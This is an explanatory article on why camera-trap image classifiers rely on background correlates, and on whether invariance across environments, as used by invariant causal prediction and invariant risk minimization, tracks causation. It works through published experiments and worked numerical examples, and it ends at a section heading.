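# Causal Features and Environmental Correlates in Image Recognition: Does Invariance Across Environments Track Causation?

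## Camera traps and what a classifier can learn from them

An image classifier is a program that learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. If most of the cows in those examples stand on grass, the program can score well by recognising cows, grass or some blend of the two, and you can't tell which from its score on similar pictures. One proposed way to tell is to compare sites. Animals look much the same from one site to the next and scenery doesn't, so whatever predicts the species equally well everywhere should belong to the animal. Fergus (2026) notes in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* that photographs from automatic wildlife cameras are now a reference case for problems of this kind.

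The best-known illustration is a set of three cow photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), printed with the labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, returned for them. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also by the water, was labelled "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, and "cow" may have ranked sixth for the one on the beach. Measuring the effect requires many photographs of the same species against recorded backgrounds.

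### What a camera trap records

A camera trap is a camera with a heat or motion sensor that biologists leave in one spot to photograph whatever passes. They use the pictures to look for endangered species, follow populations over time and learn when animals are active. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues estimate in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* that people label around three images a minute by hand and spend close to 500 hours per project. At some locations, up to 70% of the photographs show no animal, because wind in the trees, a car or a hiker set off the sensor. Biologists therefore want a classifier that they can train once and then use at cameras that weren't in its training data.

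Camera traps are useful for studying what a classifier learns because no photographer composes the images. Human photographers centre their subjects and wait for good light, whereas a camera trap takes the same view thousands of times, so the background at each location stays nearly constant while the animals change. The drawback, as *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* points out, is that photographs from one camera are not independent of one another. Ten cameras may yield more than ten thousand training images with only ten backdrops among them.

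A camera trap's background is only nearly fixed. Rastikerdar and Guan (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, studied three cameras in the Serengeti. At two of them the scenery changed with the seasons, and at the third the camera shifted position. They trained a small classifier partly on early photographs from each camera and tested it on later ones from the same camera. Accuracy fell by 9 to 28 percentage points between the first third of the record and the last. Some of that fall may come from a change in the mix of species. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, found that both backgrounds and species mixes drifted over time in a collection of 546 stationary cameras.

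### The 2018 test at unseen cameras

Beery and colleagues built their test from 57,868 images taken at 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes such as "coyote", "bobcat" and "bird". They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same while the backgrounds changed. They chose ten locations at random for training, used nine others only for testing, and used the last one for validation, to decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained on photographs from even days and tested on photographs from odd days. Alternating days keeps the seasons alike in both sets, so a classifier's score at these locations measures how well it handles new photographs of a familiar place.

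The researchers took Inception-v3, a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on 13,553 wildlife images. They measured its top-1 error, the share of photographs for which its first guess is wrong. On whole images, excluding empty ones, the error was 19.06% at the seen cameras and 41.04% at the unseen ones.

The researchers checked three other explanations for the higher error at unseen locations. The network might have relied on backgrounds because it also had to decide whether a picture was empty, but the errors were much the same with empty pictures included, at 20.83% for seen locations and 41.08% for unseen ones. Single frames might also have been too hard to classify, since cameras shoot in short bursts and biologists flip between frames when one is unclear. Counting a burst as correct if the network got any frame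 in it right lowered the errors to 14.92% and 28.69%, but the second was still nearly double the first. Finally, the seen and unseen test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so the researchers thought a shift in class frequencies probably did not explain the higher error.

That last check doesn't rule out that the network learned which animals usually appear at each camera. The overall mix of animals can match even when each camera has its own distinctive mix, as in this dataset. A network that had learned "this view usually means opossum" would do well at the seen cameras and lose its advantage at new ones, even if the overall mixes matched.

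More data of the same sort helps, but slowly. Beery and colleagues fitted lines to the error for each species and estimated that a species needs about 500 training images to reach a given error at seen cameras and about 10,000 to reach the same error at unseen ones. The fits were loose (an average r² of 0.261), so the factor of twenty is rough. Detecting animals carried over to unseen cameras much better than identifying their species. The average precision of a separate network that only had to draw a box around the animal fell from about 77% at seen cameras to about 71% at unseen ones. Its error rose by roughly 30%, compared with 115% for the classifier.

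They also tried to fix the problem directly with a training method that rewards the network for naming the species and penalises features that reveal the location. This did not improve on the baseline. These results are for a 2018 network. Newer networks do far better at many new sites, though in Jeon and colleagues' collection a 2025 species classifier scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

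### What cropping removes and what it leaves

If the background causes the gap, removing it should close the gap. Beery and colleagues retrained the classifier on crops, rectangles cut tightly around the animal. Error fell to 8.14% at the seen cameras and 19.56% at the unseen ones.

Cropping halved the error at unseen cameras and cut the gap between seen and unseen cameras from about 22 points to 11. This is only weak evidence that the background had been doing harm, because error also fell by more than half at the seen cameras, where the background was familiar and, if anything, useful. Much of the gain must have another cause, most likely the animal's size in the image, since a network that takes in a small square picture gets far more detail of a distant coyote from a crop than from a whole scene. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain from cropping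 of around 25% on a much larger dataset, using a score that weighs every species equally, but that gain could also come from either cause. Cropping barely changed the ratio between the two error rates. Even with most of the background removed, error was still more than twice as high at unseen cameras as at seen ones.

A rectangle around an animal still contains some background, between the legs and in the corners, which might explain the remaining gap. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, used a program to trace the outline of each animal in the same dataset and blanked out everything outside it. The table compares their results for one of their networks, BEiTV2, with the older ones.

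| Study | What the classifier gets | Error, seen cameras | Error, unseen cameras | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues | Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Beery and colleagues | Crop | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Whole image | 14.1% | 47.0% | 32.9 | 3.3 |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Crop | 9.9% | 25.0% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Crop, background blanked out | 10.8% | 24.5% | 13.7 | 2.3 |

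Blanking out the rest of the background had almost no effect on BEiTV2 and made two other networks slightly worse at unseen cameras. The outlines were poor for small animals and infrared pictures, which may partly explain these results. A bigger limitation is that the unseen images come from the validation set, which in the original split is a single camera. A single camera can have unusual animals as well as unusual scenery, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. In both experiments, though, a classifier with hardly any background to rely on still made more than twice as many mistakes at a new location.

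Cameras differ in more than their backgrounds. Some use infrared at night and others a white flash, so the same bobcat appears grey in one picture and coloured in another. One camera points along a trail and photographs animals side-on at ten metres, while another sits so close to the path that it captures only a flank or a foot. Poor light causes motion blur. Bushes hide legs and tails at some sites, and a coat that stands out against snow is hard to see against dry grass. When tested on crops from unseen cameras, the 2018 classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84, a mistake that removing the background would not fix. Species frequencies also differ from camera to camera, which shifts the odds on every doubtful picture. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, notes that vegetation, lighting, camera placement,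 occlusion and posture can all vary independently of which species is in the frame.

So "the animal looks the same everywhere" is a reasonable approximation for body shape or the rings on a tail, but a poor one for the pixels a given camera records of them.

### How a fallen tree comes to mean deer

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2020), an industry report from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, uses an invented example to show how a classifier can come to rely on the background. Suppose that 99% of the images from one camera show deer, and that a fallen tree is in view of that camera and no other. A classifier can then be right 99% of the time at that camera by predicting deer whenever it recognises the tree. It would have learned nothing about deer, so it would be useless at any other camera.

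An *environment* is a setting in which data are collected under one set of conditions. For camera traps, this usually means one camera location, but researchers decide what counts as a separate environment. They could treat the same camera in the dry season and in the wet season as two.

A *representation* is the set of features that a network computes from an image before its last step, which weighs them to pick a label. One feature may respond to a deer's outline and another to a fallen trunk. The outline is an animal feature, a property of the pictured animal. The trunk is an environmental correlate, something in the setting that is correlated with the species in the data. The network represents both as numbers, with nothing to mark which one belongs to the animal.

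*Ordinary training* adjusts the network to minimise its average error over all the training images pooled together. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Formally, it searches for the function f that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, n the number of images and ℓ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The formula doesn't include which camera took each image. Suppose there are two cameras with 1,000 images each. The one with the tree has 990 deer and 10 raccoons, and the other has 990 raccoons and 10 deer. The rule "tree means deer, no tree means raccoon" is right on 99% of the pooled images. A rule based on the animal itself that fails on the blurred 5% is right on 95%. Of these two, ordinary training favours the tree rule because its average error is lower. At a third camera with no tree and equal numbers of each species, the tree rule labels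 every image a raccoon and is right half the time, while the animal rule is still right on 95% if the pictures are no worse.

Why the tree and the deer go together is a question for a *structural causal model*. This is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back, plus an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. For a camera trap a simple version has five arrows: the location determines the background, the location affects which species turn up, the species shapes the animal's appearance, and appearance and background each feed into the image. No arrow joins tree and deer. They are correlated because the location lies behind both, and once the location is known the correlation disappears: at the first camera the tree is in every picture, raccoons included, so it can't help to tell one animal from another there. (Light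 is different. It changes through the day at every camera, so darkness can go with a species even within one location.)

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the effects follow. This differs from selecting cases where the variable already has that value. A biologist who selects the archive's pictures with the fallen tree will find deer in 99% of them. But if she drags a similar tree in front of the second camera, she will keep photographing raccoons, unless the tree attracts deer. In that case, the diagram should have included an arrow from the tree to the animal.

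Researchers can also intervene on the photographs. In *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025) cut animals out of Serengeti pictures and pasted them onto randomly chosen empty scenes, which breaks the tie between species and place in the added training images. Performance at locations held back from the ordinary training images rose by 8% (± 2%). But the empty scenes came from those same test locations, so the program had already seen the backgrounds, though not with real animals in them. It also did markedly worse on about one species in six.

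In the usage that *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) traces to statistics, a *spurious correlation* is one that isn't causal. It arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others, so changing one of the pair would not change the other. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs also offer a more practical definition, under which a correlation is spurious for a classifier meant for use in new environments if it holds only in the training environments. The correlation between the fallen tree and deer is spurious under both definitions. Darkness and a strictly nocturnal animal go together at every camera, so their correlation is not spurious under the practical definition, but it is under the causal one, because switching on a floodlight would not turn the animal into something else.

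## The view that what stays the same is causal

The fallen tree is associated with deer at one camera and is absent from all the others. Such a feature could be detected by comparing cameras and distrusting any feature whose connection with the species changes between them. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs argued for this briefly when discussing a classifier they had trained to tell coyotes from raccoons. They wrote that the animal's presence causes the annotation, the label a person gives the picture, and that animals change little between cameras, whereas foliage is completely different at each location. The causal features should therefore be invariant, and a classifier trained with a method that favours invariant features should rely more on the animal.

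With the unstated steps written in, the argument runs like this:

1. The animal in the picture causes the annotation.
2. Animals look much the same at every camera.
3. Foliage and the rest of the scenery differ from camera to camera.
4. So the features that cause the annotation are invariant, and the features of the scenery are not.
5. So a classifier that may use only invariant features will use the animal.

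A feature is "invariant" here if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment (*predictive invariance*). For example, if a ringed tail is invariant and 95% of the images showing one at one camera are labeled "raccoon", the same percentage holds at every other camera.

The argument contains two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is that if a feature causes the annotation, its connection with the annotation holds everywhere. The second is the converse, that if a feature's connection with the annotation holds everywhere, the feature causes the annotation. Steps 1 to 4 are an argument only for the first. Step 5 also needs the second, because a training method has no list of causal features, only data in which some features are invariant and others aren't. A feature shared by all deer may not distinguish them from other animals. For example, every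 deer in the archive has four legs, but a classifier that took four legs to mean "deer" would mislabel every coyote.

Cloudera Fast Forward Labs found a counterexample in their own photographs, where raccoons appeared only at night, so darkness looked like an invariant feature. They concede that a method which favours invariance could well learn to associate night with raccoons, and that separating the two would require more environments, including pictures of raccoons in daylight. The variation in foliage between cameras doesn't solve the problem with darkness. Step 5 follows only if every environmental correlate, including any that nobody thought of, varies from camera to camera.

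### Why a causal relation should hold everywhere

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. He wanted an alternative to the view that explaining something means bringing it under a law. Elsewhere he objects to sorting generalisations into laws and accidents with nothing in between. Woodward (1997), the earliest of the three papers, also discusses the related notion of *autonomy*, which comes from econometrics. An equation is autonomous if it stays the same when an intervention replaces another equation in the system.

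In a structural causal model, causal relationships are invariant almost by definition, because intervening on one variable leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. So if the model is right, interventions on variables other than the annotation don't change how the annotation depends on its direct causes.

How widely this view applies depends on which changes count as relevant. For Woodward, invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant while holding only over a limited range. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs use the example of water, which boils at 100°C, but not on top of a tall mountain. Temperature causes boiling in both places, but the simple relation changes because the model leaves out air pressure. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a deeply racist society that denies an education to people with dark skin, who therefore can't read. Dark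 skin leads to illiteracy there, but only because of how that society treats people, and the link would disappear if it treated them equally.

So even inferring invariance from causation is safe only for a complete set of the label's direct causes. An annotator may label a picture "raccoon" because of the rings on the animal's tail, but write "unknown" if the picture is blurred. The rings are a cause of the label, but unless the set also includes sharpness, their relationship to the label will differ between a camera that takes sharp pictures and one that doesn't.

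### When invariance is a sign of causation

Some earlier theories defined causes by what a free agent could bring about by acting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons why that basis seems inadequate. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2003) argues in *Two theorems on invariance and causality* that manipulation is irrelevant as long as the right kind of variation occurs, whatever brings it about. This helps with camera traps, since nobody assigned the animals to their backgrounds.

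Cartwright asked when one may infer causation from invariance, and her answer depends on what varies. She considers only deterministic systems with linear equations. In an invented system of this kind, warmth, w, determines both the leaf cover in a wood, L = 2w, and the thickness of the deer's coats, C = 10 − w. It follows that C = 10 − L/2, and this equation is true in every season even though leaf cover has no effect on coat thickness.

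If warmth changes while the laws stay the same, the equation linking coats to leaves always holds. So would any other true equation about this wood, so holding up under this kind of change is no evidence of causation. The equation can fail if something sets the leaf cover directly, overriding the law that ties it to warmth. For example, at w = 4 the leaf cover is 8 and the deer's coats are 6 thick. If a gale then strips the trees, L drops to 0 and the equation predicts coats of 10, but the coats are still 6.

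Cartwright proves that under this overriding kind of variation, a true equation is causally correct if and only if it stays true whatever values one gives to the variables on its right-hand side, singly or in any combination. The equivalence fails if only the values change and the laws never do. She finds a substitute test for that case, which checks whether an equation predicts the correct change in the effect when one cause varies through a source of its own and every other independent source of variation in the system stays fixed. An investigator would have to know those sources, including the ones behind factors they haven't identified.

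The differences between cameras could be of either kind. Comparing cameras may reveal that the leaves are irrelevant if someone has cleared the brush around one of them, but not if the cameras higher up are simply colder, because leaf cover and coats will then go together at every camera. Cartwright admits that she doesn't know how to tell the two kinds of variation apart in practice, even in her own imagined randomised experiment.

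### Invariant causal prediction, step by step

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They start with a target variable Y, a list of candidate causes X₁, …, Xₚ and data from several environments. They assume that the candidates include some set S\* for which

Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε (summing over the variables in S\*),

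where the coefficients γₖ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in S\*. The X's themselves can have any distribution. The assumption deliberately leaves out the word "cause". A separate result supplies the connection: in a linear structural causal model in which Y has no hidden causes in common with the candidates, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that no environment intervenes on Y.

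*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) then goes as follows:

1. Take every subset of the candidates, including the empty one. For each, regress Y on the subset and test whether the regression is the same in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
2. Discard every subset that fails the test.
3. Report the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets, in other words their intersection.

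The method's guarantee depends on taking the intersection. S\* is itself one of the subsets, so if it passes the test, the intersection can't contain anything outside S\*. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects S\* at most 5% of the time, so with a probability of at least 95%, every variable that ICP reports belongs to S\*. ICP may still miss causes or report none. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and ICP reports no causes.

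Peters and colleagues simulated 100 different settings with 1,000 data sets each. ICP named a false cause at most about 5% of the time, within its guaranteed limit, whereas the error rates of the rival methods reached 40% or more. But ICP often left out true causes. It was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which uses noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, was best in 54.

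A simple example shows why the intersection matters. Let Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η, where ε and η are independent noises with variance 1, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. X₁ has variance 1 in environment A and variance 4 in environment B. Environment C is the same as A except that η has variance 4.

| Y regressed on | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (variance of Y) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
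| X₁ (slope) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ (slope) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ (slopes) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

Starting with only A and B, the empty subset fails because Y has a larger variance in B. X₂ alone fails because its slope, the variance of Y divided by the variance of X₂, is 2/3 in A and 5/6 in B. X₁ alone passes, but so do X₁ and X₂ together. X₁ and X₂ can be treated as two readings of Y, with errors ε and η. Both errors have variance 1, so the best estimate of Y is the simple average of the two readings, however much X₁ varies.

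The joint regression is therefore perfectly stable across A and B, even though half its weight is on X₂, an effect of Y. It's also more accurate than the regression on X₁ alone, with an error variance of 0.5 rather than 1. ICP correctly returns X₁ because {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass its stability test and X₁ is the only variable they share. A method that picked the most accurate stable regression would wrongly choose the joint one.

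In environment C, the extra noise makes X₂ a less accurate measure of Y, and the best weights move to 0.8 on X₁ and 0.2 on X₂. Keeping the weights from A and B would give an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using X₁ alone. A and B differ only in the spread of X₁, and no amount of that variation would have changed the joint regression. The weights changed in C because C alters how X₂ is generated.

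With unlimited data, each added environment either enlarges the set of causes that ICP can identify or leaves it unchanged. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this set includes every cause if each candidate variable has some environment in which an intervention on that variable alone shifts its mean or spread. In some models, a single intervention on a well-placed cause is enough. Intervening on a variable unconnected to all the others does not enlarge the set.

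They also applied the stability test to yeast genes, treating ordinary yeast and strains in which biologists had deleted a single gene as two environments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the deletion strains, so the empty subset failed the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. That makes YPL273W a plausible cause, but a difference can also fail to reach significance because there is too little data. Such a mistake is fairly harmless for ICP, since passing an extra subset can only shrink the intersection, but it would matter much more to someone who treated every stable regression as causal.

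### What cameras do to the assumptions

ICP's most important assumption is that the environments do not directly affect the target, Y, though they may change Y's causes by any amount. In an example from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, someone who wants to know what makes shops sell more might use counties as environments. That works if the county affects sales only through the candidate causes, such as store size, staffing and nearby competitors.

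Suppose B violates the assumption by differing from A only in ε, the noise in Y, which has variance 4 instead of 1. The slope on X₁ is still 1, but the errors are more spread out, so the true cause fails the test. The other three subsets also fail, so ICP returns no causes. It would be worse if the true set failed and a wrong one passed. Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, ICP will then usually still return only direct or indirect causes of Y, not its effects. They also suggest a weaker test for when the analyst believes that at most a few environments affected Y directly but doesn't know which.

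If the target is the species in front of the lens, camera location does affect it, because different animals live in different places. Suppose an indistinct brown flank appears in 80% of deer pictures and 20% of raccoon pictures at every camera. Where the two species are equally common, a picture with such a flank shows a deer 80% of the time. Where only one picture in ten shows a deer, the figure is about 31%. Each species looks the same at both cameras, as step 2 of the argument requires, but the flank isn't predictively invariant. Step 1 avoids the problem by making the annotation the target, since an annotator who goes only by the picture will label it the same way wherever it came from. Whether that's the right account of image recognition is disputed.

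Hidden common causes are another difficulty. If rain darkens the ground and also brings out salamanders, and rain isn't among the candidates, dark ground may look like a cause. An analyst also can't create environments by splitting the data however she likes. If she split the data from A by whether X₂ was high or low, Y would lie above the line Y = X₁ in one half and below it in the other, and X₁ would fail the test. Any split that depends on Y, or on something Y causes, can make a cause fail in this way.

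Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is hard to apply to photographs mainly because it needs a list of candidate variables. Ten candidates have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can test quickly. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, too many to test every subset. Testing them would also be pointless, because the same pixel can show a tail in one picture and a bush in the next. A method for images first has to build features worth testing, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to do this.

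### What coping with every change would prove

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. They infer this from the agent's performance, without searching through subsets. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes in order to score well. A classifier can count as one, with the label as its action and accuracy as its score.

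The changes they consider are *local interventions*. Each applies a fixed function to one variable, regardless of the values of the others. It might set the variable to a constant, shift it by some amount or flip it from yes to no. A *mixture* carries out one of several local interventions with given probabilities. The agent receives a description of the change and responds with a policy, a rule for choosing actions in the changed world. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every mixture of local interventions, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the score. This result holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider.

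The reconstruction works by finding the points where the agent's best guess changes. In the brown flank example, as the share of deer rises from zero, the best guess is "raccoon" at first and switches to "deer" when deer pass 20% of the pictures. Someone who knew only that switching point could work out that the flank is four times as likely on a deer as on a raccoon. Richens and Everitt show that enough switching points, from enough different mixtures, determine every arrow and every probability.

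The theorem holds approximately for imperfect agents. If the regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most proportional to it, though the reconstruction may omit weak causal connections. The converse also holds, since an agent with a good causal model can use it to choose good policies. The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because an agent would need at least the same knowledge to cope with unannounced changes.

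Doing well at new cameras still doesn't show that a classifier is causal. The theorem requires good performance under every mixture of local interventions on all the variables in the model, whether or not the agent observes them. For a camera trap, these interventions could include removing the rings from raccoons' tails, or making the fallen tree appear at other sites with any chosen probability. The 2018 test used nine unseen locations in one region. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller range of changes to have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove it.

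An ordinary classifier also applies one rule at every camera, while the agent in the theorem can switch rules whenever the world changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent the same way, as a map from interventions to policies. The theorem covers only problems in which the best policy depends on the environment, so no fixed rule can be best in every environment. A classifier that always calls the brown flank a deer will be wrong more often than right wherever deer make up less than 20% of the pictures.

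Having a causal model is also different from relying on causal features. An agent with a perfect model of the first camera could use the fallen tree to work out which camera had taken a picture, and so how likely the picture was to show a deer. It would stop using the tree if told that someone had moved it. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that a robust classifier ignores the background.

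It also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt discuss a classifier whose label Y causes the features X, as a species causes the look of a picture. Unlimited data from one environment would show how often each combination of X and Y occurs, but generally not which causes the other, because a model in which X causes Y can produce exactly the same frequencies. Without further assumptions, no method trained only on that data could guarantee good performance under every change to X and Y. Unlabelled pictures from the new environments could in principle settle the direction, because intervening to change the mix of species would change the pictures if the species causes the picture, but not if the picture causes the species.

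## How invariant risk minimization looks for stable features

When invariant causal prediction (ICP) has too many candidate variables to test every set, Peters and colleagues suggest either assuming that only a few are causes or first dropping those that don't help predict the target. Both shortcuts still need a list of candidate variables, which a photograph doesn't provide. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out that causation happens between the things a camera captures, and it's reasonable to assume it doesn't happen between pixels.

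In *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the network builds its own variables. ICP either includes a variable in its set or leaves it out, but a representation can depend on the background slightly more or less. Ordinary neural network training, which improves a network in many small steps, can therefore search for a stable representation.

Their running example is a classifier for cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. If the two animals are equally common, and camels stand on pasture in 20% of their pictures in the first country and 10% in the second, then a green background means "cow" with a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. When the two collections are shuffled together, as is standard practice, green is right 85% of the time, and no one can tell from the pooled data that its reliability varied. Parascandolo,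 Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, find the same loss in training itself, because averaging the corrections from all environments discards whether they agreed.

In both countries, the best guess from colour is that green means cow. The countries differ only in how confident that guess should be, and IRM relies on this difference.

### What counts as an invariant predictor

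Call the representation Φ (phi) and the final classifier w. The full predictor is w∘Φ, which means applying Φ to the image and then w to the result. The risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the predictor's average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues define w∘Φ as an *invariant predictor* across a set of environments if the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in all of them:

w ∈ arg min over v of Rᵉ(v∘Φ), for every environment e.

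Here v is any classifier that could replace w, and "arg min" means the classifiers with the lowest risk. With squared error or cross-entropy (a loss that is especially large for confident mistakes), the best classifier outputs the average label among images with the same features. The definition requires that average to be the same in every environment where those features occur. For a yes-or-no label, this requirement is predictive invariance. Background colour fails it because the best classifier that uses background colour outputs 0.8 for green in one country and 0.9 in the other.

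IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being optimal on top of Φ in every training environment.

The sum is the ordinary training error, with each environment counted once. Without it, a useless representation would be enough, because the constraint alone is easy to satisfy. For example, a representation that turns every image into the same number is invariant whenever each class is equally common in every environment.

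### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y in each environment and the variance of the remaining error.

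| Y regressed on | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Error variance, σ² = 10 | Error variance, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (the cause) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ (the effect) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

When Y is regressed on X₂ alone, the coefficient is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X₂, or 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), so it changes with σ². Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments.

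Ordinary training relies mostly on the effect, X₂, because it tracks Y more closely than the cause, X₁, does. The noise between Y and X₂ has variance 1, while the noise between X₁ and Y has variance 10 or 20. On the pooled data, the best weights are about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. In a new environment with σ² = 0.1, those weights give an error variance of about 0.88, compared with 0.1 when predicting from X₁ alone. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a more extreme environment in which somebody sets X₂ to a million, which throws the pooled prediction off by more than 900,000 but doesn't affect the prediction from X₁.

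Training for the worst environment instead of the average across environments doesn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. In this example, any such weighting gives X₂ a coefficient of at least 0.909.

ICP returns no causes here because the noise in Y differs between the environments. IRM's definition compares only the best predictions, not the size of the remaining errors, so X₁ satisfies it.

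IRM is less cautious than ICP, however, because it picks the most accurate stable predictor, which can include an effect. Given only environments A and B from the earlier ICP example, it would choose the joint regression on cause and effect. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in linear models, having enough sufficiently different environments rules out such cases.

They also ran a version with ten causes and ten effects. In four of the eight set-ups, they scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed causes with effects, much as a photograph mixes animal and background. They report that IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ordinary training or ICP in all eight. ICP can't unscramble variables, so its poor performance on the scrambled set-ups isn't surprising.

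### From a constraint to a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier on top of it in every environment, and a neural network passes through thousands of candidates during training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) treat the environments as players in a game. Each player controls one classifier in a group whose outputs are averaged, and the players take turns adjusting their own classifiers to lower their own risk. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of classifiers, the points where no player can lower its risk by changing its own classifier correspond exactly to the invariant predictors.

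Arjovsky and colleagues instead replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how badly w violates the equations that the best classifier in each environment would satisfy. This penalty changes smoothly, unlike the distance between w and the best classifier. Suppose a representation contains X₂ multiplied by a tiny number. The best classifier undoes the shrinking with an enormous coefficient, so the distance is huge, then drops suddenly to zero when X₂ disappears. Training by small steps can't follow such a drop.

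That opens a loophole, since multiplying Φ by a small number and w by a large one leaves every prediction as it was but shrinks the penalty. To close it, they fix w at the number 1 and let Φ do all the work. The result is the practical version, *IRMv1*:

minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient ∇w evaluated at w = 1.

Φ is now the entire predictor and outputs a score. A large positive score means "surely a cow", and a large negative one means "surely a camel". The number w multiplies the score, so increasing it makes the network's predictions more confident. The gradient ∇w is the rate at which the risk in environment e would change if w changed slightly. The bars and the square keep the penalty from being negative, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily it counts against ordinary error. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) says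 the penalty captures how much the representation "can be improved by locally scaling itself".

In the cow example, suppose a classifier uses only colour and, after training on the pooled data, is 85% confident in each answer. The matching score is 1.73, the logarithm of 0.85/0.15. With cross-entropy, the gradient in each country is the score times confidence minus accuracy, with the subtraction done first. In the first country the classifier is too confident, and the gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087. In the second it isn't confident enough, and the gradient is −0.087. The two gradients cancel, so ordinary training leaves the classifier as it is. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.015. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape, and is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both countries, has no penalty.

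*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) works out the penalty for a model with one coefficient, β. In each environment the penalty is (qβ² − cβ)². For squared error, q is the average of the feature squared, and c is the average of the feature times the label. The penalty is zero if β is 0 or c/q, the best coefficient in that environment. For X₁ in the three-variable example, c/q is 1 in both environments, so a coefficient of 1 makes the penalty zero in both. For X₂, c/q is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, so only a coefficient of zero makes the penalty zero in both.

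IRMv1 is a looser test than the definition. It checks whether rescaling all the scores together would reduce the loss, so a network can pass even if it is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, as long as the two balance out within each environment. A low penalty in training also may not carry over to new data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes methods with similar training penalties but clearly different test results.

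### Coloured digits

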